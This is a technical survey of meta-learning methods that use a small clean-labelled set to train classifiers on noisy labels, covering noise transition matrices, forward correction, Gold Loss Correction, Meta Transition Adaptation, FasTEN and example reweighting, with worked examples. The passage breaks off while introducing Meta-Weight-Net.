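# Using a small set of clean labels to guide training on noisy labels: meta-learning methods and their guarantees

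## Label noise, trusted labels and the two-level training problem

Learning with noisy labels means training a classifier when some of the training labels are wrong. Meta-learning methods for this problem add a much smaller set of examples with checked labels and use it to guide how the classifier learns from the larger set.

Chest X-rays are a typical case. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) published about 112,000 of them with diagnoses that a language-processing program had extracted, with some errors, from medical records. For a later competition, a board of radiologists re-read some 30,000 randomly chosen images, looking for the lung opacities that suggest pneumonia. Bernhardt, Castro and colleagues (2022), in *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints*, compared the two sets of labels for 26,684 images and built a benchmark in which 12.6%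 of the labels are wrong. Other large X-ray collections also get their labels from reports in this way, according to *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), while collections labelled entirely by experts often hold fewer than 1,000 images. Zhu, Zhang and Ren (2026), in *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise*, describe a similar situation in banking, where automated systems raise huge numbers of fraud alerts and investigators can check only a few.

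The large collection is the noisy set, and the small, checked one is the clean set, which papers also call meta data, trusted data or gold data. Training on both can work better than training on either alone. In *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016) used a million clothing photographs from the web, plus 50,000 with checked labels. A network trained on the noisy million reached 68.9% test accuracy, and one trained on the clean 50,000 reached 75.2%. Training on the noisy images first, with a correction for the noise, and then on the clean ones gave 80.4%.

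### Why networks memorise wrong labels

A deep network has enough parameters to fit labels unrelated to the images. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) reports that standard training fitted completely random labels perfectly. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, test error then approached 90%, the error rate of random guessing.

The usual training loss, cross-entropy, pushes a network to fit wrong labels. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the recorded label, and its gradient with respect to that label's output score is the predicted probability minus 1. Suppose the network has learned the general pattern. The gradient then has magnitude 0.01 for a correctly labelled image whose label is predicted at 0.99, but almost 1 for a wrongly labelled image whose recorded label is predicted at close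 to 0. Most of the remaining loss comes from the wrong labels, and a flexible network can remove it by fitting those images individually.

Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, measured memorisation of wrong labels on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, after replacing 40% of the labels with a random wrong digit. After five passes through the data, their small fully connected network still gave the true digit for 95.7% of the wrongly labelled images. Memorisation began around the twelfth pass. After 200 passes the network reproduced 98% of the wrong labels, and its accuracy on clean test images had dropped from a peak of 96.5% to 65.9%. Its predictions carried almost no information about freshly drawn wrong labels on test images, so it had memorised the errors on particular images without learning a rule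 behind them.

*Reason to Rote* (2025) shows that language models trained on addition problems also learn the right answers first and the planted wrong ones later. But *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) reports that small networks fitted the noisy labels before the clean ones, on both modular arithmetic and MNIST, under full-batch training, where every update uses the whole training set. The proposed cause is that each noisy example can produce a larger signal. Remedies that stop training early or keep only low-loss examples depend on the usual order and would fail in such a setting.

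### Types of noise

The pattern of the errors matters as well as their number. Under symmetric noise, every wrong class is equally likely. Some papers draw the replacement label only from the wrong classes. Others draw it from all classes, so with ten classes a stated rate of 40% makes only 36% of the labels wrong. Symmetric noise is fairly mild because, with ten classes and replacements drawn only from the wrong ones, the true class remains the most common label among its own examples until the noise rate reaches 90%.

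Under class-dependent noise, the probability of each labelling error depends only on the true class. Symmetric noise is a special case. Zhu and colleagues give the example of annotators who label wolves as huskies at a steady rate, regardless of the photograph. Pair-flip noise, a version common in experiments, relabels a fixed share of each class as one neighbouring class. Once that share passes 50%, most examples of a class have the wrong label.

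With instance-dependent noise, the probability of an error also depends on the individual example. A blurry X-ray, for instance, is more likely to be misdiagnosed than a sharp one. This type of noise is probably the closest to most real labelling, and it can mislead evaluation as well as training. Bernhardt and colleagues compared two image classifiers on labels with 40% noise. When the noise was symmetric, the better classifier also scored higher on the noisy labels. When it was instance-dependent, the classifier that scored higher on the noisy labels (46.5% against 45.9%) scored lower on the true labels (65.8% against 69.9%). The risk of choosing the wrong model in this way is much of the reason for collecting a clean set.

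### The noise matrix and forward correction

A noise matrix T describes class-dependent noise completely. Its entry T_ij is the probability that an example of true class i is labelled j, so each row sums to 1. The counts that Bernhardt and colleagues published for the X-ray benchmark give a 2×2 example:

| True class, according to the radiologists | Labelled "opacity" | Labelled "no opacity" |
|---|---|---|
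| Opacity (6,012 images) | 3,956 / 6,012 = 0.658 | 2,056 / 6,012 = 0.342 |
| No opacity (20,672 images) | 1,296 / 20,672 = 0.063 | 19,376 / 20,672 = 0.937 |

The overall error rate is 12.6%, but a third of the images with an opacity lack the label. About 1,250 of the 3,352 errors are artificial, because the researchers took the radiologists' labels for one ambiguous group of diagnoses and flipped 10% at random.

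Write Y for the true label, Ỹ for the noisy one, and p(Y|x) for the clean posterior, the probability of each true class given the image x. The law of total probability gives

p(Ỹ = j | x) = Σ_i p(Ỹ = j | Y = i, x) · p(Y = i | x)

If the noise is class-dependent, the first factor does not vary with x and equals T_ij. In matrix form, then,

p(Ỹ | x) = Tᵀ p(Y | x)

If an X-ray has a 60% chance of showing an opacity, the chance that its noisy label is "opacity" is 0.6 × 0.658 + 0.4 × 0.063 = 0.42. A network that learns the noisy label probabilities exactly will therefore output 0.42 and classify the image as healthy, even though it more likely shows an opacity. If we know T, we can recover the true probability as (0.42 − 0.063) / (0.658 − 0.063) = 0.60. This works only if the two rows of T differ. If they were equal, the noisy label would carry no information about the true class, and T would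 have no inverse.

Forward correction builds this relation into training. The network's output f(x) represents the clean posterior, and the training code multiplies it by Tᵀ before the loss compares it with the noisy label. For the X-ray above, an output of 0.60 becomes 0.42 and gives an expected cross-entropy of 0.680, the lowest possible value. An output of 0.42 becomes 0.31 and gives 0.706. Training on noisy labels thus pushes the output to 0.60, and at test time the network is used without the matrix. Patrini and colleagues proved that, for any invertible T and a broad family of losses that includes cross-entropy, the corrected loss on noisy data has the same minimiser as the ordinary loss on clean data. They also analysed backward correction, which multiplies the vector of losses by the inverse of T and equals the clean loss on average.

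In one of their experiments on CIFAR-100, 60% of the images in each class were given the label of a similar class. A standard network reached 17.1% accuracy because it had mostly learned the wrong labels. Forward correction with the true T reached 68.4%, about the accuracy of training without added noise, but with an estimated T it reached 15.9%. These are single runs, but a gap of about 50 points is unlikely to be due to chance.

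### Why noisy labels alone do not fix the matrix

The main difficulty is that the noisy set gives us only the left side of the equation, and many combinations of a matrix and a clean posterior have the same product. For the X-ray whose noisy probability of "opacity" is 0.42, the matrix in the table could be correct and the chance of an opacity 60%, or the labels could contain no errors and the chance could be 42%. A flexible classifier can fit the whole noisy set equally well under either explanation, even though they give different chances that the patient has an opacity.

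T is not identifiable, meaning that the distribution of the noisy data does not determine it uniquely. *Dual T* (2020) states that this holds when nothing is known about the clean labels. According to *Learning Noise Transition Matrix from Only Noisy Labels via Total Variation Regularization* (2021), a matrix is consistent with the noisy data if the noisy posterior of every example is a weighted average of the matrix's rows.

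T can be estimated from anchor points, which are examples that belong to one class with probability 1. For an X-ray that certainly shows an opacity, the clean posterior is (1, 0), so the equation makes the noisy posterior equal to the first row of T, here (0.658, 0.342). Patrini and colleagues use this in a procedure that needs no checked labels. They train an ordinary network on the noisy set, find the image to which it gives the highest probability of each class, and take its predicted probabilities for that image as the corresponding row of T.

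The procedure can fail if the network models the noisy posterior badly, which Patrini and colleagues suspected on CIFAR-100 with its few images per class. It can also fail if the data contain no anchor points. If the clearest X-ray in the collection has only a 90% chance of an opacity, the procedure estimates the row as (0.60, 0.40) instead of (0.658, 0.342), and more data will not fix the error. *Are Anchor Points Really Indispensable in Label-Noise Learning?* (Xia, Liu and colleagues, 2019) gives a five-class example in which a small error in the matrix changes the predicted class. With the true matrix, the fourth class has a probability of 0.30 and the third 0.25. With a matrix that differs by about 2%, in two entries, the probabilities are 0.26 and 0.28.

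Instance-dependent noise is harder to handle because every example may have its own matrix. An anchor point then reveals the errors only at that example, unless one adds assumptions about how the matrix varies.

### The two-level problem

A clean set supplies the missing information. For each candidate matrix, we train a classifier on the noisy set as if that matrix were right, then choose the matrix whose classifier does best on the clean set. Let φ be the quantity we choose, w the parameters of the classifier f, N the size of the noisy set and M the much smaller size of the clean set.

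Outer level: choose φ to minimise the clean loss, (1/M) Σ_i ℓ( f(x_i; ŵ(φ)), y_i ), over the clean set

Inner level: ŵ(φ) is the w that minimises the training loss L(w, φ) over the noisy set

*Meta Transition Adaptation for Robust Deep Learning with Noisy Labels* (Shu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) poses the problem in this form, with φ = T and forward correction in the inner problem. In the X-ray example, this formulation can separate explanations that the noisy set cannot. The matrix in the table and the "no errors" matrix both reach a noisy loss of 0.680. On clean examples of the same kind, 60% of which show an opacity, the classifier trained with the first matrix has an expected loss of 0.673, and the one trained with the second has 0.738. This comparison needs only the true labels of the clean examples, while counting errors, as in the table, also requires the noisy label of every checked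 image.

The outer level can choose any of three things. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks*, a survey first posted in 2020, treats correcting the loss, reweighting the examples and refurbishing the labels as separate families, with meta-learning as a way to infer the adjustment automatically. The two-level problem can take each of the other families as its outer choice. With K classes they compare as follows:

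| Outer choice φ | Inner loss on one noisy example | Numbers to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Noise matrix T | ℓ( Tᵀ f(x_i), ỹ_i ) | K(K − 1) |
| Example weights v_i | v_i · ℓ( f(x_i), ỹ_i ) | N |
| Corrected labels q_i | ℓ( f(x_i), q_i ) | N(K − 1) |

A noise transition matrix for ten classes has 90 free entries, which a modest clean set may be enough to estimate, but it can represent only class-dependent noise. Per-example weights and corrected labels can account for errors that vary between examples, but the number of unknowns grows with the noisy set, so the outer level can overfit the few clean examples unless something restricts it. Weights are also more limited than corrected labels, because they can remove a mislabeled example's influence but cannot recover its true class.

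Solving the problem exactly would require fully training a network for every candidate φ. Practical methods instead take one trial training update, called a look-ahead step, to estimate how a change in φ would affect the clean loss.

### Three different guarantees

Papers in this field attach the words "consistent" and "provable" to claims of quite different kinds.

A classifier-consistent method learns a classifier that converges to the best clean-data classifier as the noisy set grows. Forward correction is classifier-consistent if T is the true matrix. This guarantee doesn't cover how to obtain T, and with a wrong matrix forward correction converges to the wrong classifier.

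An estimate of T is statistically consistent if it converges to the true matrix as the number of samples grows. Anchor points give a consistent estimate if they exist and the network models the noisy posterior accurately. Shu and colleagues claim that, under their own conditions, the matrix that minimises the clean loss is also a consistent estimate. Their claim applies to the exact solution of the two-level problem, which their algorithm only approximates.

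The optimiser converges when its updates settle down, typically at a point where the gradient of the clean loss with respect to φ (the hypergradient) is close to zero. More training steps help it converge, but more data may not. It can still converge to a poor matrix, for instance if the clean set is tiny or unrepresentative.

A statistical guarantee also doesn't ensure that training will reach the solution it describes. When T is correct, forward and backward correction both have the same minimiser as training on clean data. Yet in the CIFAR-100 experiment, with the true T, forward correction reached 68.4% accuracy and backward correction 36.8%. Patrini and colleagues attribute the difference to numerical trouble with the matrix inverse or to a loss that is harder to optimise.

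## Learning the noise matrix and the classifier together

Forward correction needs the right noise matrix to work well, so the simplest way to use a clean set is to estimate the matrix once and then train with it. Other methods keep revising the matrix while the classifier trains.

### Gold Loss Correction

Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2018), in *Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks*, introduced the one-off method under the name Gold Loss Correction. It has three steps:

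1. Train an ordinary network on the noisy set, with no correction. Its outputs approximate the probabilities of the noisy labels, p(Ỹ|x).
2. Run this network on the clean examples. For each true class i, average the predicted probabilities over the clean examples of that class. The average is row i of the estimated matrix.
3. Train a new network from scratch with the matrix fixed, using forward correction on the noisy examples and the ordinary loss on the clean ones.

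If A_i is the set of clean examples with true class i, the second step computes

T̂_ij = (1/|A_i|) Σ_{x in A_i} p̂(Ỹ = j | x)

Suppose the clean set contains three X-rays with an opacity, and the first network gives them probabilities of 0.72, 0.60 and 0.66 for the label "opacity". Averaging these gives the first row of the matrix, (0.66, 0.34). The anchor-point procedure of Patrini and colleagues would take the whole row from a single unchecked image.

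The averaging needs only the true labels of the clean examples, because the network supplies the noisy label probabilities. A cruder version counts how often the network's top prediction is each class. Hendrycks and colleagues tried this and found the result heavily biased. If annotators labelled 70% of cats as dogs, a network that has learned the noisy labels well will predict "dog" for every cat. Counting then gives an estimate that 100% of cats were labelled as dogs, while averaging the probabilities gives 70%.

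The justification for averaging starts from an identity:

T_ij = p(Ỹ = j | Y = i) = ∫ p(Ỹ = j | Y = i, x) p(x | Y = i) dx

The clean examples of class i are draws from p(x | Y = i), so averaging over them approximates the integral. But the first factor, p(Ỹ | Y, x), depends on both the true class and the image, and the network takes only the image as input. Replacing this factor with p(Ỹ | x) is valid if the true class adds no information about the noisy label once the image is known. Hendrycks and colleagues prove that this holds when every image has one definite class. They also consider it reasonable for real labelling, because annotators work from the image without access to the true label.

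The assumption fails when a program flips the true labels of ambiguous images, which biases the average. Most experiments in this field create noise this way, including most of those by Hendrycks and colleagues. The bias was probably small because nearly all the images have one clear class. In one experiment, the assumption held exactly because Hendrycks and colleagues drew the noisy labels from the outputs of a weakly trained network. Those labels were right only 40% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 7% on CIFAR-100.

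They also tested how much a better matrix would help, using CIFAR-100 with flipped labels and 5% of the data trusted. Substituting the true matrix lowered the average error across all noise levels by only 0.96 percentage points. Recalibrating the first network's overconfident probabilities made no difference, and neither did adjusting the matrix to reproduce the observed frequencies of the noisy labels.

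*Noise-Aware Framework for Correcting Corrupted Labels* (2026) adapts the two-stage idea to data with no checked labels. Its algorithm selects a subset of the noisy data that appears to be clean, trains a model on that subset, and uses the model's predictions in place of the true labels when it builds the noise matrix. The selection step is the weak point, because a filter that mostly keeps easy examples produces a model that is least reliable on the hard ones, where labelling errors are likely to be most common.

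### Meta Transition Adaptation

Gold Loss Correction keeps the matrix fixed in its third step, even if the new classifier does badly on the clean set. Meta Transition Adaptation, by Shu and colleagues, uses the loss on that set to revise the matrix at every training update.

Write W for the classifier's weights. Let G(W, T) be the average forward-corrected loss on a batch of noisy examples, and C(W) the average ordinary loss on a batch of clean ones. With step sizes α and β, each iteration draws one batch of each kind and makes three updates:

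1. Look-ahead step: Ŵ(T) = W − α ∇_W G(W, T)
2. Matrix update: T_new = T − β ∇_T C(Ŵ(T))
3. Real update: W_new = W − α ∇_W G(W, T_new)

The algorithm first makes a trial update to the classifier's weights W, using a noisy batch and the current noise matrix. It then computes the clean loss at the trial weights and changes the matrix to reduce that loss. Finally, it discards the trial weights, returns to W, and repeats the update on the same noisy batch with the new matrix.

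The clean examples affect the classifier only through the noise matrix, which has 90 free entries when there are ten classes. This limits how far the classifier can overfit them, but the method also makes less use of each clean label than Gold Loss Correction, which trains the classifier on the clean examples too.

A plain gradient step on T can make an entry negative or leave a row that doesn't sum to 1. Shu and colleagues write the update for T itself, but they describe their experiments in terms of "softmax parameters". A softmax turns any list of numbers into positive numbers that sum to 1, so applying it to each row keeps the row a valid set of probabilities.

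### Deriving the hypergradient

The matrix update needs the gradient of the clean loss with respect to T. The clean loss C contains no T, so the matrix can affect it only through the look-ahead weights. By the chain rule,

∂C/∂T_ij = ∇_W C(Ŵ) · ∂Ŵ/∂T_ij

Differentiating the look-ahead formula gives the second factor:

∂Ŵ/∂T_ij = −α ∂/∂T_ij [∇_W G(W, T)]

Putting the two together,

∂C/∂T_ij = −α ∇_W C(Ŵ) · ∂/∂T_ij [∇_W G(W, T)]

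The dot product compares the clean gradient with the change in the noisy gradient that a larger T_ij would cause. If it is positive, the hypergradient is negative and the update raises T_ij. The updates thus move the matrix towards values for which a step on the noisy batch reduces the clean loss more.

The cross-entropy loss on a noisy example with label k is −log s, where s = Σ_i T_ik f_i(x). Its derivative with respect to T_ik is −f_i(x)/s, and its derivatives with respect to entries in other columns are zero. A photograph labelled "dog" therefore directly affects only the probabilities that each true class is labelled "dog". The other entries change because each row must sum to 1.

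The look-ahead step is a drastic simplification. In the exact two-level problem, Ŵ(T) would be the result of training to the end, and its derivative would be

∂Ŵ/∂T_ij = −H⁻¹ ∂/∂T_ij [∇_W G(W, T)]

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the noisy loss with respect to the weights. For a network with 20 million weights, H has 400 trillion entries. The one-step version puts the number α where the exact formula has H⁻¹. It also ignores the effect that earlier values of T had on the current weights.

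### An example with one weight

Suppose there are two classes, 0 and 1, and symmetric noise flips each label with probability e. The classifier has a single weight w and gives class 1 the probability p = σ(wx), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function. Training starts with w = 0 and an estimated flip rate of e = 0.1. The noisy batch contains one example, with x = 1 and noisy label 1, and the learning rate α is 1.

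Forward correction gives the noisy label 1 the probability

q = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e)p

At w = 0 both p and q are 0.5. The derivative of q with respect to w is (1 − 2e)p(1 − p) = (1 − 2e)/4, so the loss −log q has the derivative −(1 − 2e)/2. The look-ahead step gives

ŵ = (1 − 2e)/2 = 0.5 − e = 0.4

Raising e by a small amount lowers ŵ by the same amount, so ∂ŵ/∂e = −1.

Now suppose the clean batch holds one example, also at x = 1. If its true label is 0, the clean loss is −log(1 − σ(ŵ)), and its derivative with respect to ŵ is σ(0.4) = 0.60. If the true label is 1, the derivative is 0.60 − 1 = −0.40. Multiplying by −1 gives the hypergradient. With a matrix step size β of 0.1, the rest of the iteration is as follows:

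| | Clean label 0 | Clean label 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hypergradient with respect to e | −0.60 | 0.40 |
| New flip rate e | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| Weight w after the real update | 0.34 | 0.44 |

The estimated flip rate e rises when the clean label contradicts the noisy one and falls when they agree. As e rises toward 0.5, the noisy example moves the weight less. At e = 0.5 it would have no effect, since its label would be equally likely to be right or wrong.

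The clean example doesn't have to resemble the noisy one. A clean example at x = −1 with true label 0 gives the same result as one at x = 1 with label 1, because the two losses depend on w in the same way. Similarly, a clean photograph of a horse can affect the dog column of the matrix if a deep network uses some of the same weights for both images.

The example also shows that looking only one step ahead can make a correct estimate of the flip rate worse. Suppose that examples at x = 1 truly belong to class 1 with probability 0.9, the true flip rate is 0.1, and the batches are very large. The noisy label is then 1 in 82% of cases. Training again starts from w = 0 and e = 0.1, so the estimated flip rate is correct. The look-ahead step reaches ŵ = 0.256, where the classifier gives class 1 a probability of 0.56. Because this is far below 0.9, a larger step would have reduced the clean loss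 more. A smaller e produces a larger step, so the hypergradient is positive (0.215) and the update lowers e from 0.10 to 0.08.

Later in training, e moves back up towards its true value. If e has drifted down to 0.05 and the classifier has fully fitted the noisy labels under that value, the classifier gives class 1 a probability of 0.856, which is too low. The hypergradient is now −0.024, so e rises, but at only about a ninth of the earlier speed. Early in training, then, the matrix partly controls the speed of learning, and it may take a long time to recover from the resulting errors. This example does not settle whether the true matrix is the solution to the full two-level problem.

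This makes the starting point important. Shu and colleagues start from the Gold Loss Correction estimate. Starting instead from the anchor-point estimate, which needs no clean labels, gave a somewhat worse final classifier in most settings. The gap was largest on CIFAR-100 with 80% class-dependent noise, where the method reached 33.3% accuracy from the Gold Loss Correction estimate and 16.8% from the anchor-point estimate.

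### Meta Loss Correction

Wang, Hu and Hu (2020), in *Training Noise-Robust Deep Neural Networks via Meta-Learning*, describe nearly the same algorithm under the name Meta Loss Correction. They call its three updates Virtual-Train, Meta-Train and Actual-Train. The main differences are in how the method stores and initializes the matrix.

Meta Loss Correction learns the entries of T directly. After each gradient step, it sets negative entries to zero and divides each row by its sum. For example, a row of (0.95, −0.02) becomes (1, 0). An entry at zero can grow again because its gradient does not shrink with its size. With softmax parameters, each parameter's gradient is proportional to the entry it controls, so an entry that starts close to zero changes very slowly. This may be another reason why Meta Transition Adaptation depends on a good initial estimate, especially with 100 classes, where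 most entries start very small.

The published algorithm starts from a random matrix. Kye, Choi and colleagues (2021) report in *Learning with Noisy Labels by Efficient Transition Matrix Estimation* that it actually relies on a strong prior for the matrix and on gradient clipping (a cap on the size of each update), neither of which the original paper mentions. When they ran the method, they trained the network for 75 passes through the data without correction before starting to update the matrix.

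Wang and colleagues define T_ij as the probability that true class i gets label j, so their loss should use Tᵀf(x), but it uses T f(x). The two are equal for symmetric noise. For the X-ray matrix and an image with a 60% chance of an opacity, Tᵀf gives (0.42, 0.58), while T f gives (0.53, 0.41), which does not sum to 1. The code may use the correct version, but anyone who implements the method from the paper should use Tᵀ.

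Wang and colleagues tested whether the look-ahead step matters or whether the extra clean data is enough. Their comparison method modeled the noise with an additional network layer and alternated between ordinary training on the clean set and training on the noisy set. It beat a network with no correction, but Meta Loss Correction beat both on CIFAR-10 under three types of noise. The hypergradient therefore seems to help beyond the benefit of having clean labels.

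*DAC-MR* (2023) also learns the noise matrix at the outer level, but it replaces the clean loss with a data-augmentation consistency term, which penalises the classifier when its predictions differ between altered copies of the same image. Consistency is weaker evidence than a checked label, because a classifier can make the same mistake on every copy.

### The cost of the hypergradient

Ordinary training runs one backward pass per update, which computes the gradient by working back through the network from the loss. Meta Transition Adaptation and Meta Loss Correction run three. The first computes the look-ahead step. The second computes the gradient of the clean loss with respect to the noise matrix, working back through the look-ahead weights and the gradient calculation that produced them. The third computes the real update.

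The second backward pass takes by far the most computation. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Faster Meta Update Strategy for Noise-Robust Deep Learning*, timed each stage of Meta-Weight-Net, which learns example weights by the same three updates, and found that this pass took more than 80% of the computation. They reported that such methods take roughly three to seven times as long as ordinary training.

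The hypergradient is a dot product over all the network's weights, so it equals a sum of one term per layer. Xu and colleagues found that the terms from a few layers approximate the total reasonably well, so they compute only those. They train a small auxiliary network that selects the layers based on the average noisy gradient in each, with a penalty that keeps the number selected near a target. The approximation also varied less from step to step than the full hypergradient. Applied to Meta Loss Correction on CIFAR-10, it cut the time per iteration from 265 to 84 milliseconds, and accuracy rose slightly at all four noise rates they tested.

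Dropping the second derivatives altogether saves more computation, but it can stop the clean set from influencing the outer choice. Nguyen and Ta (2026) show this in *Efficient Bilevel Optimization for Meta Label Correction in Noisy Label Learning*, where the outer choice is a small network that corrects labels. They first rewrote the two-level problem as a single one, which minimises the clean loss subject to the classifier fitting the corrected noisy labels nearly as well as possible. A standard algorithm for this form uses only first derivatives. But the clean loss does not contain the label corrector's parameters, so its direct gradient with respect to them is zero, and the corrector learns from the noisy set alone.

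On CIFAR-10 with 40% symmetric noise, this version reduced the clean loss well, but its test accuracy was far below that of the original method. The classifier had overfitted the clean examples, and the corrector had become much worse at correcting labels. Nguyen and Ta partly fixed this with an outer loss that mixes the predictions of the classifier and the corrector. The same algebra applies to a noise matrix T. Because C(W) does not depend directly on T, a method that omits the mixed second derivative needs some other way to use the clean labels to update the matrix.

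### FasTEN: a new estimate for every batch

Kye and colleagues avoid the hypergradient by returning to the averaging formula of Gold Loss Correction and applying it at every update. Their method, FasTEN, also corrects labels as it goes. Its network has one shared body, which extracts features from the image, and two output layers, or heads. The noisy head predicts the current label in the noisy set, and the clean head predicts the true class. Each iteration works as follows:

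1. Draw a clean batch with the same number of examples from every class, and a noisy batch of equal size.
2. For each true class, average the noisy head's predictions over the clean examples of that class. These averages form the rows of T̂.
3. Compute the clean head's loss, which is the ordinary loss on the clean batch plus the forward-corrected loss on the noisy batch, using T̂.
4. Compute the noisy head's ordinary loss on the noisy batch, multiply it by a constant, and add it to the clean head's loss.
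5. Replace the label of a noisy example with the clean head's prediction if that prediction's probability reaches a threshold. Otherwise restore the label that the example had originally.
6. Update the body and both heads with a single backward pass.

FasTEN estimates the matrix in each batch instead of updating it by gradient steps, so it has no outer optimisation of T and no step size β to choose. Each estimate is very rough. On CIFAR-100, the clean batch has one image per class, so each row of T̂ is the prediction for a single image. The errors seem to average out over many updates. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was no better with ten images per class than with two.

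The four methods compare as follows:

| Method | Form of T | What changes T | Backward passes per update | Clean examples train the classifier directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold Loss Correction | Average over the whole clean set | Nothing, once estimated | One, but in two training runs | Yes |
| Meta Transition Adaptation | Softmax parameters, started from Gold Loss Correction | Hypergradient | Three | No |
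| Meta Loss Correction | Plain entries, clipped and rescaled | Hypergradient | Three | No |
| FasTEN | Average over one clean batch | Recomputed for every batch | One | Yes |

On CIFAR-10 with 80% symmetric noise, Kye and colleagues measured total training times of 1.54 hours for FasTEN, 2.29 for Gold Loss Correction and 7.13 for Meta Loss Correction on the same graphics card. These totals partly reflect the length of each training schedule, since FasTEN made 70 passes through the data and Meta Loss Correction made 150, half of them without matrix updates.

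They also tracked the error of each estimated matrix during training, with FasTEN's label correction switched off. Gold Loss Correction estimates the matrix only once, so its error is constant. FasTEN quickly reached a similar error. Meta Loss Correction's error fell extremely slowly, which fits the weak late-stage signal in the one-weight example and suggests that its final matrix depends heavily on the starting one.

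A more accurate matrix may not be the main source of the gains. In the same CIFAR-10 setting, Kye and colleagues found that Gold Loss Correction reached 67.5% accuracy with the true matrix and 67.4% with the estimated one. FasTEN reached 74.9% with the true matrix and no label correction. Kye and colleagues suspect that training both heads on one body produces better features. Shu and colleagues report a gain of ten points over Gold Loss Correction at this noise level and credit it to estimating the matrix better. The result with the true matrix makes that explanation doubtful, although the two groups trained their networks differently. Part of the gain may come from how a changing matrix adjusts the speed of learning.

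### How FasTEN limits the damage from wrong corrections

Any method that changes labels during training can introduce new errors and then learn from them. FasTEN guards against this by changing a label only when the clean head's confidence is above a threshold, and it repeats this check each time the example comes up. If confidence later falls below the threshold, FasTEN restores the original label, so an early mistake can be reversed.

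The matrix provides a third. The noisy head trains on the current labels, including corrections, so T̂ describes the errors that remain after correction. Suppose correction has lowered the symmetric flip rate between two classes from 30% to 10%. An image with a 60% chance of being a cat now carries the label "cat" with probability 0.58. Forward correction with the current rate recovers 0.60, but the old rate would give (0.58 − 0.3)/(1 − 0.6) = 0.70. The same mechanism handles wrong corrections. If the clean head starts relabeling 5% of dogs as cats, the dog row of T̂ should soon reflect this, and the corrected loss will then give less weight to the label "cat".

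Kye and colleagues tested the safeguards on CIFAR-10 with 80% symmetric noise by replacing a growing share of the corrected labels with random ones. The accuracy of Meta Label Correction, which trains on its corrected labels without a noise matrix, fell steeply. FasTEN did no worse than its version without label correction, even when all the corrections were random. It also stayed accurate when they lowered the confidence threshold until FasTEN replaced every noisy label.

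The random replacements made this an easy test for a noise matrix, because random errors depend only on the class and a matrix can describe them completely. A clean head's real mistakes, however, concentrate on images that look like another class, such as a small dog photographed from behind, so their probability depends on the image. The matrix captures only the average rate for each class, so it will underestimate how often the corrected labels of these images are wrong. The test with a lower threshold is more informative, since the wrong labels there came from the clean head.

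T̂ also systematically understates the noise. Kye and colleagues found that it puts too much probability on the diagonal, which they attribute to overfitting on the clean examples. The shared body trains on those examples with their true labels, so the noisy head predicts the true label for them more often than it would for new images. Gold Loss Correction avoids this problem because its first network never trains on the clean set.

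## Learning example weights and corrected labels

Unlike a noise matrix, example weights and corrected labels can differ from one image to the next. But 1,000 clean images are too few to determine 49,000 separate weights, so the methods below either recompute the weights for every batch or train a small network to produce the weights or labels.

### Learning to Reweight

Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning*, compute new weights from scratch for each batch. Let w be the classifier's parameters, g_i the gradient of the loss on noisy example i, and g_clean the gradient of the average loss on a clean batch. Each iteration works as follows:

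1. Give each noisy example a weight ε_i and write the look-ahead step as ŵ(ε) = w − α Σ_i ε_i g_i.
2. Differentiate the clean loss with respect to each ε_i, at the point where all of them are zero. The chain rule from the previous section gives −α g_clean · g_i.
3. Reverse the sign, and replace any negative result with zero. A negative weight would push the classifier to raise its loss on an example, which tends to make training unstable.
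4. Divide the results by their sum, so that the weights in the batch add up to 1, and update the classifier with the weighted loss.

The weight of an example is therefore the positive part of the inner product between its gradient and the clean gradient, rescaled. Suppose the clean gradient is (1, 0) and the batch has three examples:

| Noisy example | Gradient | Inner product with (1, 0) | Weight |
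|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| B | (−0.6, 0.8) | −0.6 | 0 |
| C | (0.2, −1) | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The positive parts add up to 1, so dividing by their sum changes nothing. The weighted gradient is (0.68, 0.28), while the plain average of the three gradients is (0.13, 0.13). The weighted gradient follows the clean gradient much more closely, although the clean gradient is not part of the update.

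Dividing by the sum also fixes a problem from the one-weight example, where the flip rate partly determined the speed of learning. Ren and colleagues point out that unnormalised weights could change the effective learning rate in the same way. When the weights always add up to 1, the method can change how much each example counts but has much less control over the size of each update.

In a simple layered network, the inner product is a sum over layers, and each term multiplies the similarity of the two examples' inputs to the layer by the similarity of their error signals. For example, a photograph of a cat labeled "dog" resembles the clean cats, but its label pushes the output in the opposite direction, so the product is negative and the weight is zero. Zhang, Holtz and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Meta-Learning with Noisy Labels*, use this decomposition in a method that needs less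 computation because it has no look-ahead step. It compares the last-layer features of each noisy example with those of the clean examples, and counts a similarity as positive if the labels agree and negative if they differ.

A control experiment by Ren and colleagues makes the gains harder to interpret. With 40% symmetric noise on CIFAR-10, ordinary training reached 68.0% accuracy and their method 86.9%, but random weights reached 86.1%. They suggest that random weights act as a strong regulariser, making it harder for the network to memorise individual labels. Using gradients to set the weights seems to add little under this kind of noise. It helped more when 40% of the labels were flipped to a single class, where random weights reached 69.5% and learned weights, with ten clean images per class, reached 86.7%.

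The method also needs very few clean images. Accuracy fell by only about 2 points with 15 clean images in total, and stopped improving at around 100. Ren and colleagues conclude that the clean set works more as a regulariser than as training data. Ordinary fine-tuning on the clean images caught up with the method at about 1,000.

### Meta-Weight-Net

Learning to Reweight recomputes its weights from scratch for every batch, so an image can have a high weight in one pass through the data and none in the next. *Meta-Weight-Net* (Shu, Xie and colleagues, 2019) replaces the separate weights with a function that maps an example's current loss to a weight between 0 and 1. The function is a network with one hidden layer of 100 units, so the outer level has about 300 parameters to learn, however large the noisy set is.

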